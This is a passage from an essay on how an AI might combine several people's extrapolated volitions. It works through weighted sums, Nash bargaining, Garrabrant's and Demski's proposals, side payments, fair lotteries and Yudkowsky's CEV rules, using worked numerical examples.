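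A further comment on the post shows that weights that change from one issue to another can cause trouble even without uncertainty. A woman values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while a man values them at 100 and 150. Each disease mostly affects one sex, so it may seem reasonable to double the man's weight on prostate cancer and the woman's on breast cancer. The prostate cancer cure then scores 10 + 2 × 100 = 210 and the breast cancer cure scores 2 × 15 + 150 = 180, so the aggregator picks the prostate cancer cure even though both people value it less.

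Armstrong's argument also covers a series of choices that people know they will face. If the aggregator must choose between A and B five times and between B and C five times, always taking B gives each person 10, while maximizing the equal-weight sum gives each person 20. An aggregator acting for humanity would make many decisions, so people could lose some and win others without a coin toss. The calculation requires that utilities from separate choices add up. Armstrong's counterexample is a pair of shoes, since someone who has won the left shoe will value the right one more. In that case we have to treat the two decisions as one larger choice.

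### Deciding early and deciding late

The economist Roger Myerson had earlier obtained a closely related result by asking when a group should apply its rule. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, considers rules that select an outcome from any convex set of possible utilities. A group can apply such a rule late, after it learns which set it faces, or early, to the expected utilities available from planning for every set that might arise. If S arises with probability p and T arises otherwise, the rule F is linear when

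F(pS + (1 − p)T) = pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T).

The left side is the result of deciding early, and the right side is the expected result of deciding late. Myerson's first theorem is that a linear, Pareto optimal rule must maximize a weighted sum. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, interprets a condition of this kind as dynamic consistency, which requires an arbitrator's plan for the possible problems to have the same expected result as applying the rule to the expected problem.

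Linearity is more demanding than Armstrong's condition, which allows the weights to depend on the probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the choice will be between A and B. Maximizing the Nash product once over whole policies gives A a 5/9 chance in that case and selects C in the other. Ana's expected utility is then 0.8 and Ben's is 2.4, which maximizes a weighted sum only if Ana's utility counts three times as much as Ben's. If the probabilities are reversed, Ben's must count three times as much as Ana's. Each bargain is Pareto optimal in advance under its own probabilities, but no single pair of weights produces both.

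This matters if people could have made their agreement even earlier. Suppose they initially thought these two sets of probabilities equally likely. If they wait to learn which is correct before applying the Nash product, each expects ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 2.4 = 1.6. If they had agreed at the start, the two cases would have had even odds and each would have expected 2. A bargain that is efficient from one standpoint can therefore be wasteful from an earlier one, so it matters how much information updateless people's prior already includes.

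Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, which requires that nobody expects to do worse if the group decides early instead of late. He adds Nash's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing options that the rule did not choose leaves its choice unchanged. A Pareto optimal rule that satisfies both conditions must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. A utilitarian rule here maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, while an egalitarian one gives people equal utilities, on some fixed scales, at the highest level they can all reach. Maximin in the A, B, C example is egalitarian. It gives each person 1 if the group decides late and 2 if it decides early, so both prefer to decide early.

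The Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must sometimes give someone a reason to wait until the choices are known before bargaining. Suppose Ana and Ben have an even chance of either dividing a cake or receiving a plan worth 3 to her and 1 to him. The whole cake is worth 1 to each of them, and half is worth ½. If they wait, the Nash solution divides the cake equally, so Ana expects ½ × ½ + ½ × 3 = 1.75 and Ben expects ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75. If they decide early, it maximizes the product of their expected values by promising Ben the whole cake, which gives Ana 1.5 and Ben 1. Ana therefore prefers to wait, but both arrangements are Pareto optimal in advance, so she gains only at Ben's expense.

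With equal weights, every division of this cake gives the same total, so a weighted sum needs a way to break ties. Breaking them with the Nash product would make timing matter again. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) show that, for two people, a linear rule satisfies a weak Pareto condition if and only if it is utilitarian with what they call egalitarian tie-breaking.

Ties also explain part of the appeal of rolling a die for the pie. If all six people value the slice equally on the chosen scales, every allocation has the same total and the aggregator may as well roll. Peitler considers an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Under the Nash solution, the arbitrator tosses a coin. Peitler argues that much of the toss's appeal has other sources, since people may care about the procedure itself and a public toss prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend.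 If an unbiased arbitrator tosses the coin in secret, Peitler sees little reason to prefer the toss to simply giving one of them the item. Someone who thinks that each person is owed a chance will disagree. But in the A, B, C example both people already have a chance before the case is known, and the fixed-weight rule gives each of them more than the extra lotteries do.

Myerson's rules take the scales of utility as given. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (Baris 2018) uses a weaker form of linearity to derive a rule that doesn't depend on those scales. The rule rescales each person's utility so that their fallback is 0 and their best acceptable outcome is 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. Baris finds this rule efficient in advance when people treat the bargaining problem as a lottery over future problems.

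The result depends on whether the aggregator rescales once or at every choice. In the choice between A and B, Ana's best outcome is worth 1 and Ben's is worth 4. If the aggregator rescales at every choice, A scores 0 + 1 = 1 and B scores 1 + ¼ = 1.25, so B wins. B wins the other choice in the same way, and each person gets 1. If the aggregator rescales once over whole policies, each person's best policy is worth 2.5. The policy of A and then C scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, more than any other, and each person gets 2.

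### Cooperators who can't communicate

Agents who act separately also need common weights. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect one another. If they reason alike, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. They have different values and can't negotiate, so each has to work out which compromise the others will also pursue.

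In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and either can spend resources on the other's goals. Alice's utility equals the total amount spent on her goals. Bob's has diminishing returns: he gains √(2z) from each agent who spends z units on his goals. If both are selfish, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If Alice instead moves 1 unit to Bob's goals and Bob moves 2 units to hers, Alice gains 1. Bob gains about 1.41 from her contribution and loses about 0.71 by spending less on himself, so he is better off too.

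Such trades remain possible as long as the two agents can convert Alice's utility into Bob's at different rates. Treutlein proves this in general for agents whose utilities are sums of what each agent's actions contribute. The result is Pareto optimal if all the agents maximize the same weighted sum of utilities, with positive weights, but not if two of them use different weights and the boundaries of what each agent can achieve are smooth. At a kink in the boundary, slightly different weights may still produce an optimal result. The reasoning is close to Armstrong's, but uses a total over agents instead of an average over possible choices.

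The theorem doesn't identify the weights, but Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people select without communicating because each expects the others to notice it. Only this solution satisfies a few plausible axioms, so agents looking for a principled compromise might all find it. Treutlein calls this a judgement about what is psychologically plausible and doesn't derive it from the model. If the selfish result is the fallback, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals under the Nash solution, which raises Alice's utility to about 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.85. Maximizing a weighted sum gives the same result if Bob's utility counts about 1.9 times as much as Alice's. In general, each person's weight is inversely proportional to their gain over the fallback, so the weights depend on which fallback is used.

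Treutlein prefers this to fixing the weights by giving everyone's utilities the same variance, because that method can leave someone worse off than no compromise would. In one example, the default gives two players 0 each, and an alternative gives them −1 and 3. Their utilities already have equal variance across the possible outcomes, so the normalized sum selects the alternative and the first player loses. Treutlein adds that an updateless player would object too, since it still has prior beliefs about whether it will gain from a compromise and has no reason to join one if those beliefs imply a loss.

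### The remaining bargain over the weights

In the A, B, C example, let Ana's weight be 1 and Ben's be μ. The aggregator prefers A to B when 4μ > 1 + μ, or μ > 1/3. It prefers C to B when 4 > 1 + μ, or μ < 3. With any weight between these limits, each person expects 2. Below 1/3, the aggregator takes B and then C, so Ana expects 2.5 and Ben expects 0.5. Above 3, the figures are reversed. All three policies are Pareto optimal in advance, although two leave one person expecting less than the 1 that maximin guarantees.

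Equal weights may also be unacceptable when the cases have different probabilities. If the choice between A and B has a 90% chance of arising, equal weights give Ana an expected utility of only 0.4 and Ben 3.6, so Ana would rather always take B. Both can still do better than the 1 they each get from always taking B. For example, they could count Ana's utility three times as much as Ben's, which makes A and B tie, and break the tie by choosing A with a one-fifth chance. If they take C in the other case, Ana expects 1.12 and Ben 1.44. But many other efficient policies also give both of them more than 1, and Ana and Ben will disagree about which to choose.

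Armstrong accepts that people would have to bargain over μ and would do so only once, so they could not offset losses in one negotiation with gains in another. They could use the Nash solution or tie the weights to a currency that both value. Choosing μ by maximizing another weighted sum would require them to agree on that sum's weights first. They also can't renegotiate for each new choice, because by changing the weights between choices they would give up some of the gains that made the agreement worthwhile.

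Selfish people would agree on equal weights more readily if their prospects were symmetrical. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, imagines a society choosing one rule for an endless random sequence of bargaining problems, in which everyone expects to occupy each role equally often. Each person does best under the unweighted sum of utilities, on whatever scales the society uses. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, these people actually expect to take every role. But if Ana already expects most of the aggregator's decisions to resemble the choice between A and B, she has a selfish reason to demand a higher weight before agreeing to any rule.

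## Bargains that protect every party

Suppose Ana and Ben must divide ten hectares of land. On the utility scales chosen for them, a hectare is worth 1.01 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and having no land is worth 0. An aggregator that adds their utilities gives Ana all ten hectares, because each hectare it gave Ben would lower the total by 0.01. If Ben's utility were rescaled so that a hectare was worth 1.02 to him, he would get everything instead. The Nash product avoids this jump by multiplying each person's gain over a fallback, which here is no land for either. If Ana gets h hectares, the product is 1.01h × (10 − h), which is largest when each gets five. Rescaling either person's utility doesn't change that split.

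The product is zero if anyone gains nothing over the fallback. So if some plan makes everyone better off than the fallback, the Nash solution does too. Two AI safety researchers have used this property, Scott Garrabrant to reconcile two kinds of chooser behind the veil of ignorance, and Abram Demski to stop an updateless AI from ignoring what it learns about human values.

### Units on which the average and the minimum agree

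Garrabrant's 2022 argument starts with a utilitarian, who maximizes the average of people's expected utilities, and an egalitarian, who maximizes the lowest of them. The utilitarian needs a probability of being each person and a unit for each person's utility. The egalitarian doesn't need the probabilities but needs both a unit and a zero point for each person's utility.

Utilitarian and egalitarian rules can both fail when utilities are measured in badly chosen units. Garrabrant's Cookie Monster is a utility monster, so a utilitarian would spend almost everything on baking for him. An egalitarian has the same problem with Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and whose utility never rises more than a tiny fraction above zero. Because Oscar is always the worst off, the egalitarian would spend almost everything on cheering him up slightly.

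Garrabrant sees some hope of finding the probabilities by asking how likely one was to be each person. The zero points might come from a default outcome that could be improved for everyone at once. He does not independently propose units, but shows that the probabilities and zero points determine a set of units on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree.

In the valley example, suppose the empty valley is the zero point and the chances of being Ana or Ben are equal. The Nash solution is the half-and-half plan, which gives Ana 6 and Ben 4. We can then divide all of Ana's utilities by 6 and all of Ben's by 4.

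| Plan | Ana | Ben | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| City | 0.17 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Half forest, half city | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The half-and-half plan has both the highest average and the highest minimum. Garrabrant's proof sketch explains why this always happens when lotteries are available and everyone can gain at once. Let A be the plan or lottery with the largest Nash product, and rescale utilities so that A gives everyone 1. Suppose that another option, B, gave an average of 1 + ε, with ε > 0. Consider a lottery with a small chance t of B and otherwise A. If B gives person i a utility of bᵢ, this lottery gives them

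1 + t(bᵢ − 1).

The average utility is therefore 1 + tε. The natural logarithm of a number close to 1 is approximately that number minus 1, so the average logarithm of people's utilities is approximately tε, compared with 0 under A. For small enough t, the lottery has a higher average logarithm than A, and so a larger product, which contradicts the choice of A. So no option can have an average above 1, and the utilitarian is content with A. The egalitarian is too, because if everyone could get more than 1, the average would also be above 1.

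If the chances of being each person differ, the rule uses them as exponents. When the chance of being Ana is 80%, the rule maximizes Ana's utility to the power 0.8 times Ben's to the power 0.2. It selects a lottery with about a 77% chance of the forest and a 23% chance of the compromise, worth about 9.1 to Ana and 1.7 to Ben. Maximizing a sum of the original utilities with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would instead result in the forest for certain, leaving Ben with 1.

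We divide Ana's utilities by 6 only because the compromise gives her 6, so the argument takes its units from its answer. Someone who already believes that Ben's gains are ten times as important as Ana's has no reason to adopt those units. With other units, the two rules can disagree. If we divide Ana's utilities by 10 and leave Ben's alone, the egalitarian chooses the forest, which gives each of them 1, but the utilitarian chooses the city, which totals 6.1 against 2 for the forest. The Nash solution is the only option that both rules can choose on the same units. Garrabrant recommends it as a default when nobody has a principled way to compare people's utilities, and thinks fairness might favour it even when somebody does.

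### Rainbows and puppies

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) applies the Nash product to a different set of parties, the hypotheses an AI holds about what humans value. An AI that learns human values has to act on evidence, while an AI that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) keeps judging policies by its prior, so it is not obvious that one AI can do both.

Suppose people have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities. In "rainbow world" humans value rainbows, and filling the universe with them is worth 100. In "puppy world" humans value puppies, which are harder to make, and filling the universe with them is worth 90. Making the wrong thing is worth 0. The AI will discover which world it is in within three seconds of starting up. The table gives the expected value of its four policies under two assumptions about what has value under each hypothesis.

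| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make the wrong thing in each world | 0 | 95 |
| Make the right thing in each world | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, an updateless AI learns what humans value, because the policy of making whatever they turn out to value has the highest expected value. In the second column, the value under each hypothesis also includes what the AI would have made in the other world. If humans value rainbows, always making rainbows earns 100 for the rainbows in the actual world and 100 for those in the world where humans value puppies. The expected value of this policy is ½ × 200 = 100, compared with 95 for learning. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after seeing conclusive evidence that humans want puppies.

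A utility function can count puppies in a world that does not exist, because facts about the actual world can include facts about what the AI would have done otherwise. For example, somebody might run a detailed simulation of the other world, or mathematics might contain an adequate description of it. Demski gives the example of a person who cares what happens in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules, even when no computer is running it. One could assign zero probability to such "nosy neighbor" hypotheses, but Demski declines to because real human values may well be of this kind.

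How nosy the hypotheses must be depends on the prior. If each hypothesis cares about the other world k times as much as its own, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + k) at even odds. Learning is worth 95, so always making rainbows is better only if k is above 0.9. If the AI starts out 90% confident in rainbows, always making them is worth 90(1 + k) and learning is worth 99, so any k above 0.1 is enough.

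Demski's remedy is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses. This makes concrete "open-minded updatelessness", an earlier proposal about how updateless agents might revise their priors. The fallback is whatever an updateful AI would do, and the updateless AI picks the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback. We calculate each hypothesis's utility assuming it is true. In the second column, the updateful AI gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making rainbows would give them 200 and 0, so the bargain excludes that policy because it leaves the puppy hypothesis below its fallback.

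The fallback determines the result in this example. Any policy that is better than the updateful AI for one hypothesis is worse for the other, so no trade is possible and the largest acceptable product is zero. Making the wrong thing in each world also yields 100 and 90, so it has the same product as learning. If each hypothesis gives even slightly more weight to its own world, learning becomes the only policy that leaves neither worse off.

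Trade becomes possible if the two worlds suit different goods. Suppose rainbow world can yield 80 units of value in rainbows or 120 in puppies, puppy world can yield 120 in rainbows or 60 in puppies, and both hypotheses care equally about both worlds. An updateful AI makes rainbows in rainbow world and puppies in puppy world, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 80 and the puppy hypothesis 60. Making puppies in rainbow world and rainbows in puppy world gives each hypothesis 120, so they gain 40 and 60 respectively. The product of these gains, 2,400, is the highest any policy can achieve.

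If the prior is instead 90% rainbows, an ordinary updateless AI makes rainbows everywhere, for an expected value of 0.9 × 200 = 180, and the puppy hypothesis gets nothing. The bargain still gives the puppy hypothesis 120. Because the bargain is Pareto optimal between the hypotheses, it maximizes expected utility under some prior, in this case 60% rainbows and 40% puppies. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and the original 90/10 prior the "honest" one.

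A variant uses the hypotheses' probabilities to adjust their weights in the product. If we use the probabilities as exponents, the AI devotes 40% of rainbow world to rainbows and the rest to puppies, and it devotes all of puppy world to rainbows. The rainbow hypothesis then gets 152 and the puppy hypothesis gets 72, which is still more than its fallback of 60. Without such weights, splitting one hypothesis into two nearly identical ones would give it two factors in the product.

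### What the guarantee covers

A commenter on Demski's post thinks that always making rainbows is correct in the second column. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, the AI has no reason to find out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds mean that people care about both things. If the odds instead describe uncertainty about people's true values, he thinks the AI should look for a policy that does well by those values whatever they are. He compares this to frequentist statistics, where statisticians assume that a quantity has one true value and judge a method by how well it performs for each value the quantity might have.

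The commenter answers that nosiness undoes this distinction. If people would gladly impose their true values on versions of themselves with other values, they expect no benefit from tying the AI's values to whichever world is real. Demski replies that we know Geometric UDT to be better by our true values. That claim is too strong if the alternative is always making rainbows, because people who value rainbows get 200 from that policy and only 100 from the bargain. The bargain guarantees only that no hypothesis does worse than it would under an updateful AI. Preferring it to the all-rainbow policy requires caring more about avoiding the worst case than expected utility allows. In an earlier draft that he included with the reply, Demski appears to concede that the case for tying the AI's values to ours assumes our values are not nosy.

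Another commenter suggests giving the AI local preferences, which concern only whether its own output matches the values it observes, not what happens in other worlds. This would let the AI learn from its observations again without a bargain, but if human values are nosy, local preferences would misrepresent them.

A commenter points out that the product of two losses is positive. If the half-and-half plan were the fallback in the valley, the version with the badly sited road would leave Ana and Ben each 1 worse off and score (−1) × (−1) = 1, while the fallback would score 0. The aggregator must therefore exclude options that leave anyone below the fallback before it multiplies. The same commenter worries that when gains are smaller than 1, probability weights favour the less likely hypotheses. This doesn't happen when the weights are exponents, because the choice of units still has no effect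 on which option wins.

People with exactly opposite preferences cause more trouble. Suppose Ana wants the forest, Carl wants the opposite of whatever Ana wants, and Ben wants a library that neither of them cares about. Anything that helps Ana hurts Carl by as much, so both must gain exactly zero in any acceptable plan. The product of the three gains is then 0 × 0 × Ben's gain, which is zero whether or not Ben gets his library. Demski confirms, in reply to a commenter, that a single such pair is enough to cause this problem.

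An aggregator could leave out parties who cannot gain under any acceptable plan and maximize the product for the rest, which would give Ben his library. Near-opposites would still distort the result. Suppose no acceptable plan gives Ana or Carl more than a thousandth of a unit. Doubling a gain that small for one of them would raise the product as much as doubling Ben's gain, however large his was. If an AI considers so many utility functions that each has an exact opposite, no change can help one without hurting another. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, and suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values.

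### Hypotheses and people

Demski's parties are competing hypotheses about what humanity values, and only one needs to be right. If humans value rainbows, disappointing the puppy hypothesis harms nobody, but Ana and Ben are both real people, so disappointing either of them does harm. Demski's post does not discuss combining several people's extrapolated volitions, so applying it to CEV is an inference, and some parts of the construction apply better than others.

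The case for protecting every party is stronger when the parties are separate people. The commenter who would always make rainbows was averaging over one agent's uncertainty about its own values, on a scale where rainbows are worth 100 and puppies 90. Ana and Ben are both real, so there is no such uncertainty to average over. Their preferences also provide no common scale, but the Nash product can be computed without one.

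This fallback works badly when the parties are people rather than hypotheses. An updateful AI protects the puppy hypothesis because, if that hypothesis is true, the evidence will show it and the AI will then make puppies. But no evidence could show that Ben is the true party and Ana the false one, so an updateful AI that has learned both of their volitions still needs an aggregator. The fallback has to be something else, such as what would happen without the AI, and the protection is then only as good as that outcome.

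People also resemble the nosy hypotheses more than the others. Ana and Ben care about the same valley, so satisfying one usually means the other loses something, and Ben has no separate world where he can have his city. Exact opposites should be rarer among people than among all conceivable utility functions. Mennen remarks in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* that even terrorists who hate your freedom care a little about something besides the opposite of what you care about. Still, a single exception among billions of people would be enough to make the unmodified product fail.

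The protection also applies to a whole policy, judged in advance. Applying it to each choice separately would lose possible gains, as in the A, B, C example.

### Paying the loser

A bargain can look fair only because the list of options is too short. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, each of which Bob can exchange for $10 million and Alice for one cent. If they can only divide the tokens, and both get nothing if they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 tokens, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. Both would prefer that Bob take all the tokens and pay Alice some of the proceeds. If such payments are possible and both value money linearly, the Nash solution maximizes the total and splits it equally, giving each of them $500 million.

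One commenter objects that this solution seems to ignore Alice's inability to get $10 million per token, since the same split would be fair if she could. The post's author replies that no sensible joint plan would have Alice turn tokens into cents, and that Bob needs her agreement as much as she needs his. If Bob had paid heavily to acquire his ability, the author would reimburse him first. Another commenter thinks a purely self-interested Alice should not expect more than $1, the most she could make with all 100 tokens.

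An aggregator can therefore protect Ben without giving him half the valley. If he would accept a better-placed city elsewhere, Ana could have the whole forest. But this works only if they have something to exchange that both want.

### Fairness by lottery

Sometimes there is nothing suitable to exchange, as when two patients have an equal claim to one kidney. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that Harsanyi's theory gives no credit to a fair lottery in such cases. He held that the lottery is better because it gives both people a chance.

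The Nash product supports Diamond's conclusion. If the kidney is worth 1 to each patient and the fallback is worth 0, giving it to either patient yields a product of 1 × 0 = 0, while a fair toss yields ½ × ½ = ¼. The product multiplies people's expected utilities, so it also respects unanimous preferences among the policies it compares. It therefore satisfies Harsanyi's Pareto condition but violates the expected-utility axioms for the aggregator.

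Peitler regards that as a reason to reject the Nash solution. Suppose two people can have utilities of 1 and 0.6 or of 0.6 and 1, with a fallback of 0. Without lotteries, both options have a product of 0.6, so either is acceptable under the Nash solution. A fair coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 0.8, for a product of 0.64, so neither original option is acceptable once the toss is available. Peitler proposes instead that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when lotteries over the same options become available. He thinks fairness can mean giving everyone equal consideration without making their outcomes equal, and cites an American Arbitration Association statement that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. However, those arbitrators have facts about who is in the right, while the two patients' claims are equal by assumption.

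The same conflict arises when parties can refuse to join. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They could avoid a destructive war by building a joint successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities. But if the chance of success is 51% for staples and 49% for paperclips, the successor will pursue only staples. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge. Dai concludes that standard decision theory, which deals with individuals, may be inadequate for an agent that represents a group.

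A commenter on Mennen's post applies the example to CEV. The threshold is now 90% of the universe, and each side has a 30% chance of winning a war. If neither side may have a lower expected utility with the aggregator than without it, the aggregator cannot choose paperclips or staples outright. It has to prefer a lottery between them, such as a fair coin toss, which violates the expected-utility axioms, as the Nash product does.

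Another commenter rejects the requirement because it would protect a kidnapper who gets much of his utility from keeping a slave. A different commenter replies that CEV may be about cooperation as well as altruism, and that people who expect to lose from an AI project have a reason to shut it down. It might be enough that nobody can predict that they will lose. But the commenter who replied thinks people would have to be unable to predict this even if they knew every detail of the AI's design, because otherwise they would have a reason to study the design before deciding whether to cooperate.

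Another suggestion in the discussion, from Yudkowsky, is to make the AI's utility function depend on a coin toss. The parties toss a coin they both trust, then build an AI that maximizes either paperclips or staples. Each party has a 50% chance of success, and the AI satisfies every axiom. This works for any Pareto optimal division of the chances. A commenter finds it unsatisfying because the parties have to choose the odds themselves and the AI they build reflects only one side's preferences.

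That criticism is fair if the aggregator was supposed to work out the compromise. Any chance of paperclips between 30% and 70% leaves neither side worse off than war would, and the coin gives no reason to prefer one of these to another. Maximizing the Nash product gives 50%. If the paperclip side had a 50% chance of winning the war and the staple side 10%, the result would be a 70% chance of paperclips, so the stronger side would also get the better odds.

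A group that cares about fair chances must also avoid reopening the decision after the lottery. Garrabrant illustrates the problem with a married couple choosing a city, and we can add numbers to his example. Suppose Boston is worth 4 to the husband and 2 to the wife, Atlanta is worth 2 to him and 2.5 to her, and the fallback is worth 0 to both. The product of their utilities is 8 for Boston and 5 for Atlanta, so they choose Boston. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that they will have to move to San Francisco, which is worth 8 to him and 0 to her. If they plan on Boston otherwise, their expected utilities are 6 and 1, with a product of 6. If they plan on Atlanta, their expected utilities are 5 and 1.25, with a product of 6.25. They now choose Atlanta, because he has already gained a good chance of San Francisco and it is fairer to give her something in return.

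This violates the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, under which adding the same chance of San Francisco to both plans should not change which one the couple prefers. It could also cost them money. They might pay a fee to change their plans from Boston to Atlanta, learn that they can't go to San Francisco, and then pay again to change back. Garrabrant answers that they should decline the second change. They go to Atlanta because they judged that plan fair before they knew whether they could go to San Francisco, even though the husband has now lost his chance of going to San Francisco.

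## Fixing the rule without regard to how people decide

The couple in Garrabrant's example end up in Atlanta only if the husband keeps to a plan that they had both judged fair. Other bargains also depend on people being willing to keep to such plans, and some people may not be. An aggregator could avoid this dependence by following a fixed rule based on what people want and not on how they make decisions.

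The A, B, C example shows why fixing the rule without regard to how people decide might be better. A is worth 4 to Ben and 0 to Ana, C is worth 4 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and B is worth 1 to each. The choice is equally likely to be between A and B or between B and C. Suppose that, once everyone knows which choice they face, the aggregator proposes the outcome with the higher total but falls back on B if either person refuses. If Ana is updateless and expects Ben to accept C in the second case, she accepts A in the first. But Ben is updateful, so he refuses C. In advance, this is worth 0.5 to Ana and 2.5 to Ben. If Ana foresees his refusal, she has no reason to accept A, so they always get B and each expects 1. If the aggregator chose the higher total without asking them to confirm, each would expect 2.

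Ana's and Ben's utilities are the same throughout, so the differences come only from their decision theories. If the aim is to give people what they want, it seems wrong for Ben to gain because he is the kind of person who backs out. But people also have wishes about how to settle disagreements. If Ana wants everyone to keep earlier bargains, an aggregator that disregards her view disregards one of her wishes.

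### Acting where people agree

Yudkowsky's proposal came out five years before Dai's updateless decision theory and doesn't discuss which decision theory extrapolated people would use. His rule for combining their volitions depends on other facts about them, for which he introduces several terms.

"Spread" is the unpredictability of a volition, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana after getting one but would complain if they didn't get one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the present person. It is short if they would readily agree once it was explained, medium if they would first need a long education, and long if they would find the volition incomprehensible.

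"Coherence" is strong agreement between many volitions that have little spread or muddle on the matter, without strong disagreement from others. Stronger emotion and more settled philosophy increase coherence, and muddled opposition reduces it less than clear opposition does. "Influence" is whatever the AI does to serve goals on which people's volitions cohere.

The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

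In the valley, Ana and Ben agree that the road should not go in the wrong place. They also agree that any of the four plans would be better than an empty valley, which is worth 0 to both, but they disagree about which plan to choose. If the AI holds back because they disagree, the valley stays empty and both get their worst outcome. Holding back is harmless with pizza toppings, because people can choose their own, but Ana and Ben have to share the valley. The outcome when the AI does nothing therefore matters as much here as the fallback does in bargaining.

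Arbital's advice for such cases uses the example of two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You should look for a kind they would both like. If there isn't one, you should find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin or something similar to decide who wins. The half-and-half plan might count as an option they both like, since Ana and Ben each prefer it to a coin toss between forest and city. But the advice includes no formula for how much someone must like a compromise before it is better than letting one person win.

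Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove many disagreements, because some rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that hatreds cancel out across people, since two hostile peoples want opposite things, while goodwill adds up, since people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King want good things for everyone. He accepts that humanity may still not want anything coherent. The AI could then try extrapolating further, or try one other order for the steps, but if these also fail it must stop rather than force an answer.

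A commenter in a 2010 online discussion of how to merge preferences doubted that there is any best way to resolve direct conflicts of value. For example, if one agent wants X, another wants Y, and the amounts must add up to 1, whatever one gains the other loses. The commenter thought such conflicts were unavoidable between reasonably complex utility functions. Better information would not resolve them, just as it does not help Ana and Ben, whose utilities already describe what they want after extrapolation.

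### Why everyone is included

The amount of agreement also depends on whose volitions the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky includes all of humanity, partly for fairness, since the programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He considers Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky asks other people what general policy he should follow towards such claims, and says he will delete each adviser's name from their advice before he reads it.

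This resembles a veil of ignorance that hides very little. Without her name, Ana can't recommend giving the valley to Ana, but she can still recommend giving valleys to people who love forests.

Yudkowsky's second thought experiment also deals with differences in values. Some al-Qaeda programmers, afraid of making a terrible mistake with their AI, ask themselves how they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would refuse to implement the Qur'an or to extrapolate only Muslims' volitions, so they advise him to extrapolate everyone's. Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would give to them. Both sides know their own values and look for advice the other could accept, which is closer to a negotiation than to the reasoning of Harsanyi's observer.

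The other reason for including everyone is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. Arbital explains that Alice can't easily persuade Carol to support an AI that follows only Alice's volition, because Carol would have to expect that volition to be closer to her own than Bob's is. Extrapolating everyone's volition is an obvious option they can all settle on, and they can agree to it before anyone knows what the AI will conclude.

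"Everyone" here means people now alive. Arbital leaves out animals and the dead, because extrapolated people can decide to add them later, while including them at the start might build in a mistake. Animals could still be safe. If most people have little to gain from hurting them, a minority that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. (A fixed list also gives people reasons to manipulate who is on it.)

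### Letting people choose the rule

The January 2010 discussion began with a proposal to combine people's volitions through negotiation. Each person would have an AI with their utility function, and a random draw would later let one of the AIs take over the universe. Until then, the AIs could make enforceable agreements. In the valley, a fair draw between Ana's AI and Ben's is equivalent to the coin toss between forest and city, so their AIs could agree on the half-and-half plan instead.

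Another participant objected that letting AIs resolve their disagreements is not the best way to merge values, and that it would be fairer to merge the preferences directly, without counting their holders' bargaining power. For example, an existing claim on the valley would get Ana a better bargain, but a direct merger would ignore it.

One participant replied that this creates a bootstrapping problem. To work out what humans prefer, we need to know how to combine preferences from different sources, but to know how to combine them, we need to know what humans prefer about that. The participant who proposed direct merging answered that using an existing preference to decide what the merger should produce will only give back that same preference. If we ask Ana how to combine her wishes with Ben's, she may recommend whatever method produces a forest. The participant who raised the problem later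 became unsure that it was real, because knowing what kind of thing a preference is might clarify what a correct method requires.

Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated people replace the programmers' starting rule. Whether this makes the programmers' choice unimportant depends on how the candidate rules differ.

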